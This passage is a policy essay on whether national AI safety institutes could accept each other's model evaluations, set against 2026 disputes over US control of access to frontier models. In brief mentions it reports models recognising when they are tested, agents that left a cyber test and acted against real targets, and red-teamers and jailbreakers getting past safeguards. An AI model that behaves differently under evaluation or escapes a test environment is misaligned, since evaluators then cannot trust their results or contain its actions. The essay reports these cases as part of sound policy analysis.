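Inspecting the testers should also work for AI evaluations. The OECD has kept the same GLP principles since 1997 because they govern how a laboratory works, not which scientific methods it uses. An AI version could require an approved test plan, complete records and a named person in charge, even while methods were changing. Two or three people from partner institutes could watch one evaluation each year, since ten years between visits would be far too long. They would catch missing records and careless work but might not notice that a well-run test was measuring the wrong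 thing.

The institutes could borrow metrology's practice of publicly listing each institute's capabilities. An institute might claim that it could reliably find a model's ability to attack small, undefended networks with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, rather than declare itself competent in "cyber". If it then missed an ability that another institute had found within those limits, it could fix its methods or narrow the claim. Either would be less humiliating than losing the whole role, so institutes might be more willing to take part. The arrangement would also require no treaty.

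The OPCW's blanks and controls have fairly direct equivalents too. Before reporting that a new model can't carry out an attack, an institute could run the same test on a model known to succeed. If that model also failed, the set-up would probably be at fault. The institute could also test a model known to be weak. Any success would suggest that the tasks were leaking their answers or that the scoring was wrong. These checks would be cheap for cyber tests but very expensive for laboratory trials in biology.

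### Where the comparison fails

All five arrangements deal with things that change slowly. A chemical has the same properties in every country and decade, so one good study can serve governments for many years. AI developers, by contrast, may release a new version of a model before an institute has finished checking results on the old one. A Common Criteria certificate is a closer parallel because it applies to a particular version of a product. But a patch to a product such as a firewall usually changes only a small part of it, whereas further training can change a model's abilities in many subjects at once.

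The testers' own records would also go out of date. If AI institutes copied the OPCW's rule with one test a year, the oldest of the three grades would be about two years old. The British institute calculated that the length of software task that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, which is about fifty-fold growth in two years. An institute that was good at eliciting the older models' abilities might be poor at eliciting the new ones', so several small tests a year would be more useful than one large one.

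Trust in these arrangements also took years to build. The OECD's experts began work on the GLP principles in 1978, governments agreed to accept each other's data in 1981, and they added common procedures for monitoring laboratories in 1989. The metrology institutes had done about a decade of comparisons when they signed their arrangement in 1999. The first AI institutes are only three years old, and their methods are still unsettled. For agents, safeguards and laboratory trials, they have no agreed test methods like the OECD's, so a duty to accept each other's results would apply to few of them.

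One solution, drawn from the CCRA, is to begin with the simplest tests. The institutes could accept each other's results on automated question sets now, and on deeper tests only once they had agreed on methods for a given domain. This would save little at first, because question sets are cheap to run. Most of the savings would come from sharing laboratory trials and other deep evaluations, and in IT security, countries have been slowest to accept deep evaluations from each other.

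Even with good controls, negative results are also harder to trust for AI models than for chemicals. If a laboratory's method detects a nerve agent in a control of similar material, it would probably detect the same amount in the real sample. If one AI model succeeds with an institute's prompts, that is much weaker evidence that the prompts suit another model. A model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which makes a negative result less reliable.

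Metrology's way of setting reference values would work poorly for AI for the same reason. Errors in measuring a weight can go in either direction, so combining results from several good institutes usually gives a better estimate. Poor elicitation mostly lowers AI scores, so the reference should instead be the best performance that another institute has confirmed as genuine.

Finally, the AI models that institutes test belong to private companies, which mostly allow the testing voluntarily. Testing in other fields also depends on companies, since chemical companies pay for most of the studies that governments accept and manufacturers pay for Common Criteria evaluations. But a company can't sell a pesticide until the authorities have the safety data, and Boeing can't deliver an airliner to a European airline without EASA's approval. The OPCW holds the sample and chooses which laboratories receive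 it. An AI developer can choose its testers or refuse a second one, so the institutes can't promise each other the independent check that the OPCW's system depends on.

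## What does a country risk by relying on another's evaluation?

A country that stops testing models in one domain has to trust a foreign institute to test them well. That institute can test only with the consent of developers, most of which are American, and they can withdraw it at short notice. The country's own experts may lose the skill to judge a foreign report, and its ministers may have to defend decisions based on evidence they haven't seen. Sharing results can also expose secrets, and the foreign institute may be lenient with its own country's companies.

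### The 2026 dispute over access

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from an American model within a day. On 12 June, Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from all customers to avoid problems in complying (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes Lutnick's letter). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

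A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had tested both models before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But the order's wording also covered the institute's British staff, so they would probably have needed an exemption to test either model again during those 18 days. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant American information before Washington took similar steps.

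On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company hadn't let the British institute test it first, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

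The Financial Times cited unnamed British officials, some of whom suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

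The institute's director later told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" when it came out (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). This is good evidence that the institute didn't have the model at its release, and that Anthropic hadn't singled Britain out. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic or the US government decided to restrict access.

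On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

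Politico based its report of the request on two sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House didn't immediately respond. The report is therefore fairly well supported, but only by anonymous sources.

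The Americans reportedly wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That is reasonable if a model might find unknown weaknesses in government networks. In July, agents left a British cyber test and acted against real targets, which could have added to American caution. But the official Politico quoted gave a different reason, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

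That second explanation is hard to reconcile with a complete ban, because the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed the test. The policy may instead have been for American officials to test first and partners to follow if there was time.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

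Narayan's statement is on the record, but Gemini is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, he also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

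Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction may have lasted longer. It also excludes the three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1.

### If Britain had been the only cyber tester

If the Network had already made Britain its only cyber tester and the other nine members had closed their cyber teams, none of the ten would have had a result for Mythos 5.1 when it came out. The gap would have lasted at least 41 days, from 1 September to Narayan's speech on 12 October, and perhaps longer, because he didn't mention Mythos 5.1.

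The April test of Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of what they would have missed. The British institute was the only non-American government body with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Narayan said the government had acted on those findings. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that British financial authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre also planned to discuss the model with one another. In September, officials preparing for such a meeting would have had to rely on Anthropic's claims or whatever the US government chose to share.

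They could also have used the British results for an earlier version. But a single new version can improve much more than steady growth would predict, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed. If cyber skills had doubled every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated for software tasks, models would have improved by about 25% in 41 days, and the old results would have been slightly out of date but still useful.

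A backup institute in Canada or Australia wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would also have been outside the United States. Any second institute protects partners against poor work by the lead, but only an American one would protect them from an American restriction. The partners would then depend on the US government to share the results. A private American evaluator might be a little more independent, though it would also need the developer's consent.

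The models released on 22 September would have been easier to test because institutes could have used the public versions. But they would normally have had to test them with the developers' safeguards on, so a low score in a hacking test might only have meant that the model refused the task.

This thought experiment is flawed because the United States would also have been relying on Britain, and so would have had a strong reason to let it test the models. In a more realistic arrangement, the United States keeps its own cyber team and the other eight members rely on Britain. The United States could then cut off Britain's access to the models and lose little, while Britain and the other eight went without results. Britain would therefore have less bargaining power than its importance to the Network suggests.

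The best safeguard is therefore for both an American and a non-American institute to test cyber risks, and to agree in advance that either will share its conclusions if the other loses access. They could also agree on a notice period, as the delegates in Seoul wanted. No government would promise notice in an emergency, but governments could promise to tell their partners afterwards what the danger was and which earlier results to stop trusting.

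### Who can compel a developer to allow a test?

The EU has the clearest legal power to test models. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It may do so to check whether a company is complying with the law, if the information it has already requested isn't enough, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code.

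A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50bn, the maximum would be €1.5bn. That is a strong incentive to cooperate, but Article 92 doesn't require routine testing of every new model.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the work. They must have the right expertise, be independent of AI developers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The article neither names nor expressly excludes foreign institutes. The Commission could perhaps appoint individual specialists from the British institute, but handing the institute a whole evaluation would be a bigger step. The Commission has to set detailed rules for selecting experts, and those rules could settle whether foreign institutes are eligible.

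Confidentiality would be another obstacle. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but the British institute isn't a regulator. A company facing a fine might also challenge the institute's independence, because developers give it models under voluntary agreements. The EU would need to resolve both issues before relying on British testing for enforcement.

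The EU also probably couldn't use Article 92 to get access to a model such as Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations, because the AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the EU market.

In practice, European access has still involved negotiation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and it still didn't have Mythos 5.1. ENISA doesn't hold the Article 92 power, so its experience isn't a fair test of that power.

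| Jurisdiction | Can it compel a test? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, in certain circumstances, for models on its market | Yes, the Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |
| UK | No, the institute needs the developer's consent | It has no dedicated power over leading AI models |
| US | Not under the centre's voluntary agreements | Yes, it has used export controls to cut off foreign users |

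Before the 2024 election, a British parliamentary committee was worried by reports that the country's institute couldn't get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. The government later promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. But the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, so the change might not have given it any power to demand a model.

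In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but it does little to give government testers access to a general-purpose model before anyone uses it.

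MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee returned to the problem in November 2026. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of legal power over model access among ten gaps in British AI safety. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee recommends a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or ban a release. The British institute would remain a technical adviser.

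Keeping the UK's AI safety institute separate from the regulator is sensible. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute argues that becoming a regulator would threaten the safety institute's status as a trusted technical body. A developer might share early doubts about a model with an adviser, but would be more careful with an official who could fine the company.

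Even a British law couldn't guarantee access to models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company could choose not to sell it there. If the US government banned an American company from sharing a model that British law required it to share, the company couldn't obey both and would probably follow its own government. Legal powers would give Britain more influence over models sold there, but a partner country relying on British results before a model's release would still depend on American decisions.

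The United States doesn't have a similar problem with foreign governments, because most of the developers are on its territory. The reported September request doesn't appear to have been a legal order, but both companies had seen the US government use export controls three months earlier. American officials may therefore find it easier to stop a foreign institute from testing a model than to compel a test themselves.

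### Losing the skill to judge a report

A country that relies on foreign tests will gradually lose people who know how to run them. They may take jobs elsewhere, or stay and fall behind as the methods change. The country could then fail to recognise a faulty report.

Specialists learn little about running a test by reading about one. Members of the British institute's red team, who simulate attacks, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express. Someone who has done that can better judge whether the testers behind a report tried hard enough to bypass a model's safeguards. A specialist who has only read reports may not notice that an obvious attack is missing.

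Judging a test takes fewer people than building one, as supporters of a split can point out, but those people have to keep testing. A country with a copy of a British cyber range could run ten attempts a month on a publicly available model. This would cost about $10,200 a year at the $85 a run that AISI reported, not counting staff or computers. The results wouldn't need to be original, because the purpose would be to keep the team able to notice a broken tool or a token limit that was too low.

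This would be much harder in biology, where a realistic test can take a laboratory months. A small country could send a biologist to work on the lead's trial and, in quieter periods, mark question sets and check the statistics. That would be cheaper than running its own trial, but the biologist might be away when the government most needed advice.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest building up private testers. In their proposal for "sovereign assurance", domestic firms would evaluate AI for uses such as critical infrastructure. The British institute would help set the requirements, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. Other countries could copy this, so that their governments could turn to domestic experts if a foreign partner failed. But the firms would also need access to the models, and many of their customers might be the companies whose products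 they test.

Some specialists have to work inside government because private staff may not be allowed to see classified evidence. European aviation authorities could review the 737 MAX themselves after its crashes because they had kept their own engineers and test pilots. An AI institute should work out in advance which tests it could take over in a week, which in a year, and which it could never take over without help.

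### Explaining a decision to one's own public

Suppose Canada allows hospitals to use a new model because the British institute found that it had no dangerous cyber abilities. Attackers then use the model to shut down several hospitals. Canadian MPs would want to know what the British had tested and why their own government had accepted the result, and a minister who could only say that Britain had approved the model would be in trouble.

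The Canadian government arguably remains responsible because it made the decision. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee takes the same view of its own government, insisting that ministers, who answer to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Relying on foreign evidence is compatible with this principle only if ministers know enough about the evidence to explain their decision.

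MPs can have trouble getting answers even from an institute in their own country. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the British institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting. This may have been poor scheduling rather than evasion, but a foreign institute would have even less reason to make time for the committee.

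Ministers also limit what they tell Parliament. In January, when an MP asked which developers had given their models to the institute before release, Narayan replied that the government didn't give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). There are good reasons to keep a current test quiet, but if the British government won't name the models its institute is testing, a partner may have difficulty telling its public which British results it has relied on.

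Private evaluators create a similar problem. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to give Byrne's committee an unredacted report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, because it worried that the redacted information could help other developers move faster. The letter acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

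In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, and asked to see the report in confidence. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping its research from rivals, but this doesn't explain why a small group of MPs couldn't read the report under strict conditions. A government that relies on foreign institutes should arrange for such a group in advance.

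A country that relies on another's evaluation needs to know the criteria as well as the results. The Trump administration hasn't published its AI security framework, though organisations on both the left and the right have asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If American evaluators cleared a model under that framework, a foreign minister couldn't tell the public which standard the model had met.

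The simplest safeguard would be for the government that makes the decision to publish a short statement. It would name the institute that ran the test, explain what the test covered, and report what its own specialists thought of the test. The lead institute would agree in advance to answer written questions from the partner's parliament. Some answers would have to stay confidential, but MPs would at least know who had seen the evidence.

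### Secrets on both sides

The institutes already have to protect dangerous questions and companies' confidential information. A country that relies on foreign testing may also have to reveal information about itself. For example, to find out whether a model could attack its hospitals or power stations, it may need to describe their networks to the institute running the test.

British government work shows how sensitive that could be. Narayan said in October that two pilots using leading AI models had helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, as The Tribune reports. If a foreign cyber lead had done this work, it would have held a list of those weaknesses, which would have been very useful to an attacker until the government had fixed them all.

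A country could avoid this by asking the lead to test models only on invented networks. The country's own cyber agency would then compare the results with its real systems and keep the comparison secret. This is probably the best general arrangement, but invented networks may leave out a system that only one country uses. That country would have to test the system itself or share its details with a trusted ally.

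The same worry led the United States to make its request in September. A foreign institute with early access to a new model might use it to find a flaw in American software before the Americans have fixed it. Britain is a close ally, but its institute could still leak the flaw by accident, and some other members of the Network are less closely tied to the United States.

A time limit on the American review would be a reasonable compromise. The US government would test a model first and fix the worst weaknesses. Partners would get access on an agreed date, even if the review wasn't finished, unless the Americans had found a specific danger. Without a time limit, a review meant to protect American systems could become a permanent ban on foreign testing.

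The length of the American review would matter a great deal. Narayan said Britain's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If American agencies could work as quickly, a two-week review might be long enough for many urgent repairs. But SecureBio had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. If developers gave everyone so little time, even a three-day American review would leave the partner one day for testing. Unless developers provided models earlier, foreign institutes would usually test them after release.

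### Would an institute favour its own country's companies?

An institute may find it awkward to report that one of its country's most valuable companies has built something dangerous. Without falsifying the result, it could spend less time on elicitation, describe a worrying score cautiously, or delay publication until after an important release.

The American centre has a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards. In September 2025, it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. It found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, used the announcement to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous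 and shortsighted". The findings could be right, but other countries had reason to check them before changing which models they used.

Britain has interests of its own. In April, officials hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain, according to City AM, while the British institute was testing the company's newest model. The government is also putting £500m directly into British AI firms, and it wants people to trust AI enough to use it. When describing the Network's work to Parliament in January, a minister said that public trust was vital to AI adoption, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). None of this shows that the institute softened a result, and its reports on Anthropic's models have not been reassuring.

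One safeguard is to stop any institute from being the only tester of its own country's companies. The American centre could lead on an American model, for example, but a foreign institute would check it. The September dispute shows why this is difficult, because the government with the greatest interest in an American company may also decide whether the foreign institute gets the company's model.

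The institutes could also look for favouritism in their past results, for example where a lead and a checker ran the same cyber tasks on one model from the lead's country and one from elsewhere.

| Tester | Model from the lead's country | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institute | 30% | 50% |
| Checking institute | 45% | 55% |
| Difference | 15 points | 5 points |

The lead institute's scores are lower than the checker's for both models, perhaps because the lead is worse at elicitation in general. But the gap is 15 points for the model from the lead's own country and only five for the other. The lead might have tried less hard on the domestic model, but the extra ten points could also be due to chance or to the checker knowing that model better. The institutes would need to see the same pattern across several models before accusing anyone.

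### China's absence and American tests of Chinese models

China isn't a member of the Network. Its comparable body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together several Chinese research organisations. The Network therefore has no member well placed to get access to unreleased Chinese models, and it can't rely on its usual meetings to learn about problems that Chinese testers have found. China seems unlikely to join soon. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the US and China were moving further apart.

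So far, this has been less of a problem because Chinese developers have released models for anyone to download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released, but they are also easy to test. An institute in Kenya or Japan can download a Chinese model and rerun an American evaluation without asking either government for permission. If Chinese developers began keeping their best models private, the Network would lose that advantage.

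If the American centre shares its test, other countries can check an important claim about a downloadable Chinese model themselves, so they don't have to decide whether to trust the centre in general. This makes such models a better starting point for mutual reliance than unreleased American ones, which other countries can't check without the developer's help.

Britain's part in the July test of Kimi K3 is some evidence that a close ally trusts the American centre as a technical partner. Because British staff took part, the test doesn't show whether Britain would accept an American verdict on a Chinese model without testing the model itself. A country with close ties to China might also see a joint British and American result as the view of one political side. The Network could make such a result more persuasive by asking a member such as Singapore or Kenya to rerun part of the test, and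 by testing an American model in the same way.

### Where governments stand

Trump has rejected worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he has also dismissed international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority. From his point of view, accepting a foreign institute's verdict could let another country delay an American product. The US government also has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, so it has less need than its allies to rely on other countries' evaluations.

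A government can oppose international regulation and still cooperate on tests, however. The American centre worked with Britain on Kimi K3 and has a much smaller budget than the British institute. It could accept British evidence about a model and still leave every decision about it to Washington. The obstacle is more political than technical, since a president who objects to global rules may see even a modest agreement as a step towards them.

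Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered on 30 November to open up the British institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He has described Britain's role as that of an "honest broker", and in September he told business leaders that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. He also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety in 2027.

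Britain has also tried to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters reported in April that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, insisted this wouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. In a separate speech, she described a choice between a Britain that shapes its own AI future and one "left at its mercy" (DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). Britain asks others to rely on its tests but needs American consent to carry them out, so a partner that accepts British results takes on part of that dependence.

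The middle powers could reduce this risk somewhat by working together. The EU has legal power over models on its market, Britain has experienced testers, and France and Canada both have their own AI developers. A company that could ignore one of these governments might be less willing to lose access to all their markets. However, the governments would have to agree on what to demand, and they still couldn't easily get an American model that the US government wanted to keep in the country.

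The European Commission objected to the June export controls, arguing that security was a common problem and that the measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. But it has also built its own enforcement powers. The EU may find it easier to accept a foreign result as one piece of evidence than to give up a test it might later need to defend in court.

Japan has long accepted that governments may oversee AI in different ways. In 2023, when it chaired the G7, the group's Hiroshima Process produced voluntary principles for advanced AI that each jurisdiction could apply in its own way. Japan's main AI law, passed in 2025, relies mostly on cooperation and sets no penalties for developers. This position is compatible with sharing test results, since Japan could accept a British result without adopting British rules. It would be harder to reconcile with an agreement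 requiring every country to restrict a model that received a particular score.

South Korea has a more immediate concern about access. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of its institute, warned that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage, according to Yoo. South Korea has its own testers and has run models in the Network's exercises. If it lost access to new American models, its testers could still check downloadable ones, but they couldn't find out what the most advanced private models can do.

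A country with no institute has no testing team to give up, so relying on Britain doesn't make it less capable. Its alternative may be the developer's own report, or no information at all. Even an imperfect British result could be an improvement, particularly if the country's hospitals or banks are about to use the model.

A country that relies on a foreign evaluation should still find out what the test left out. The lead institute may have tested the model only in English, or on a cyber range unlike the country's old government computers. One official who understands evaluations could read the report, ask the lead institute about these gaps and arrange a small local test. That would cost far less than a national institute and give the country a way to notice when the foreign result didn't apply.
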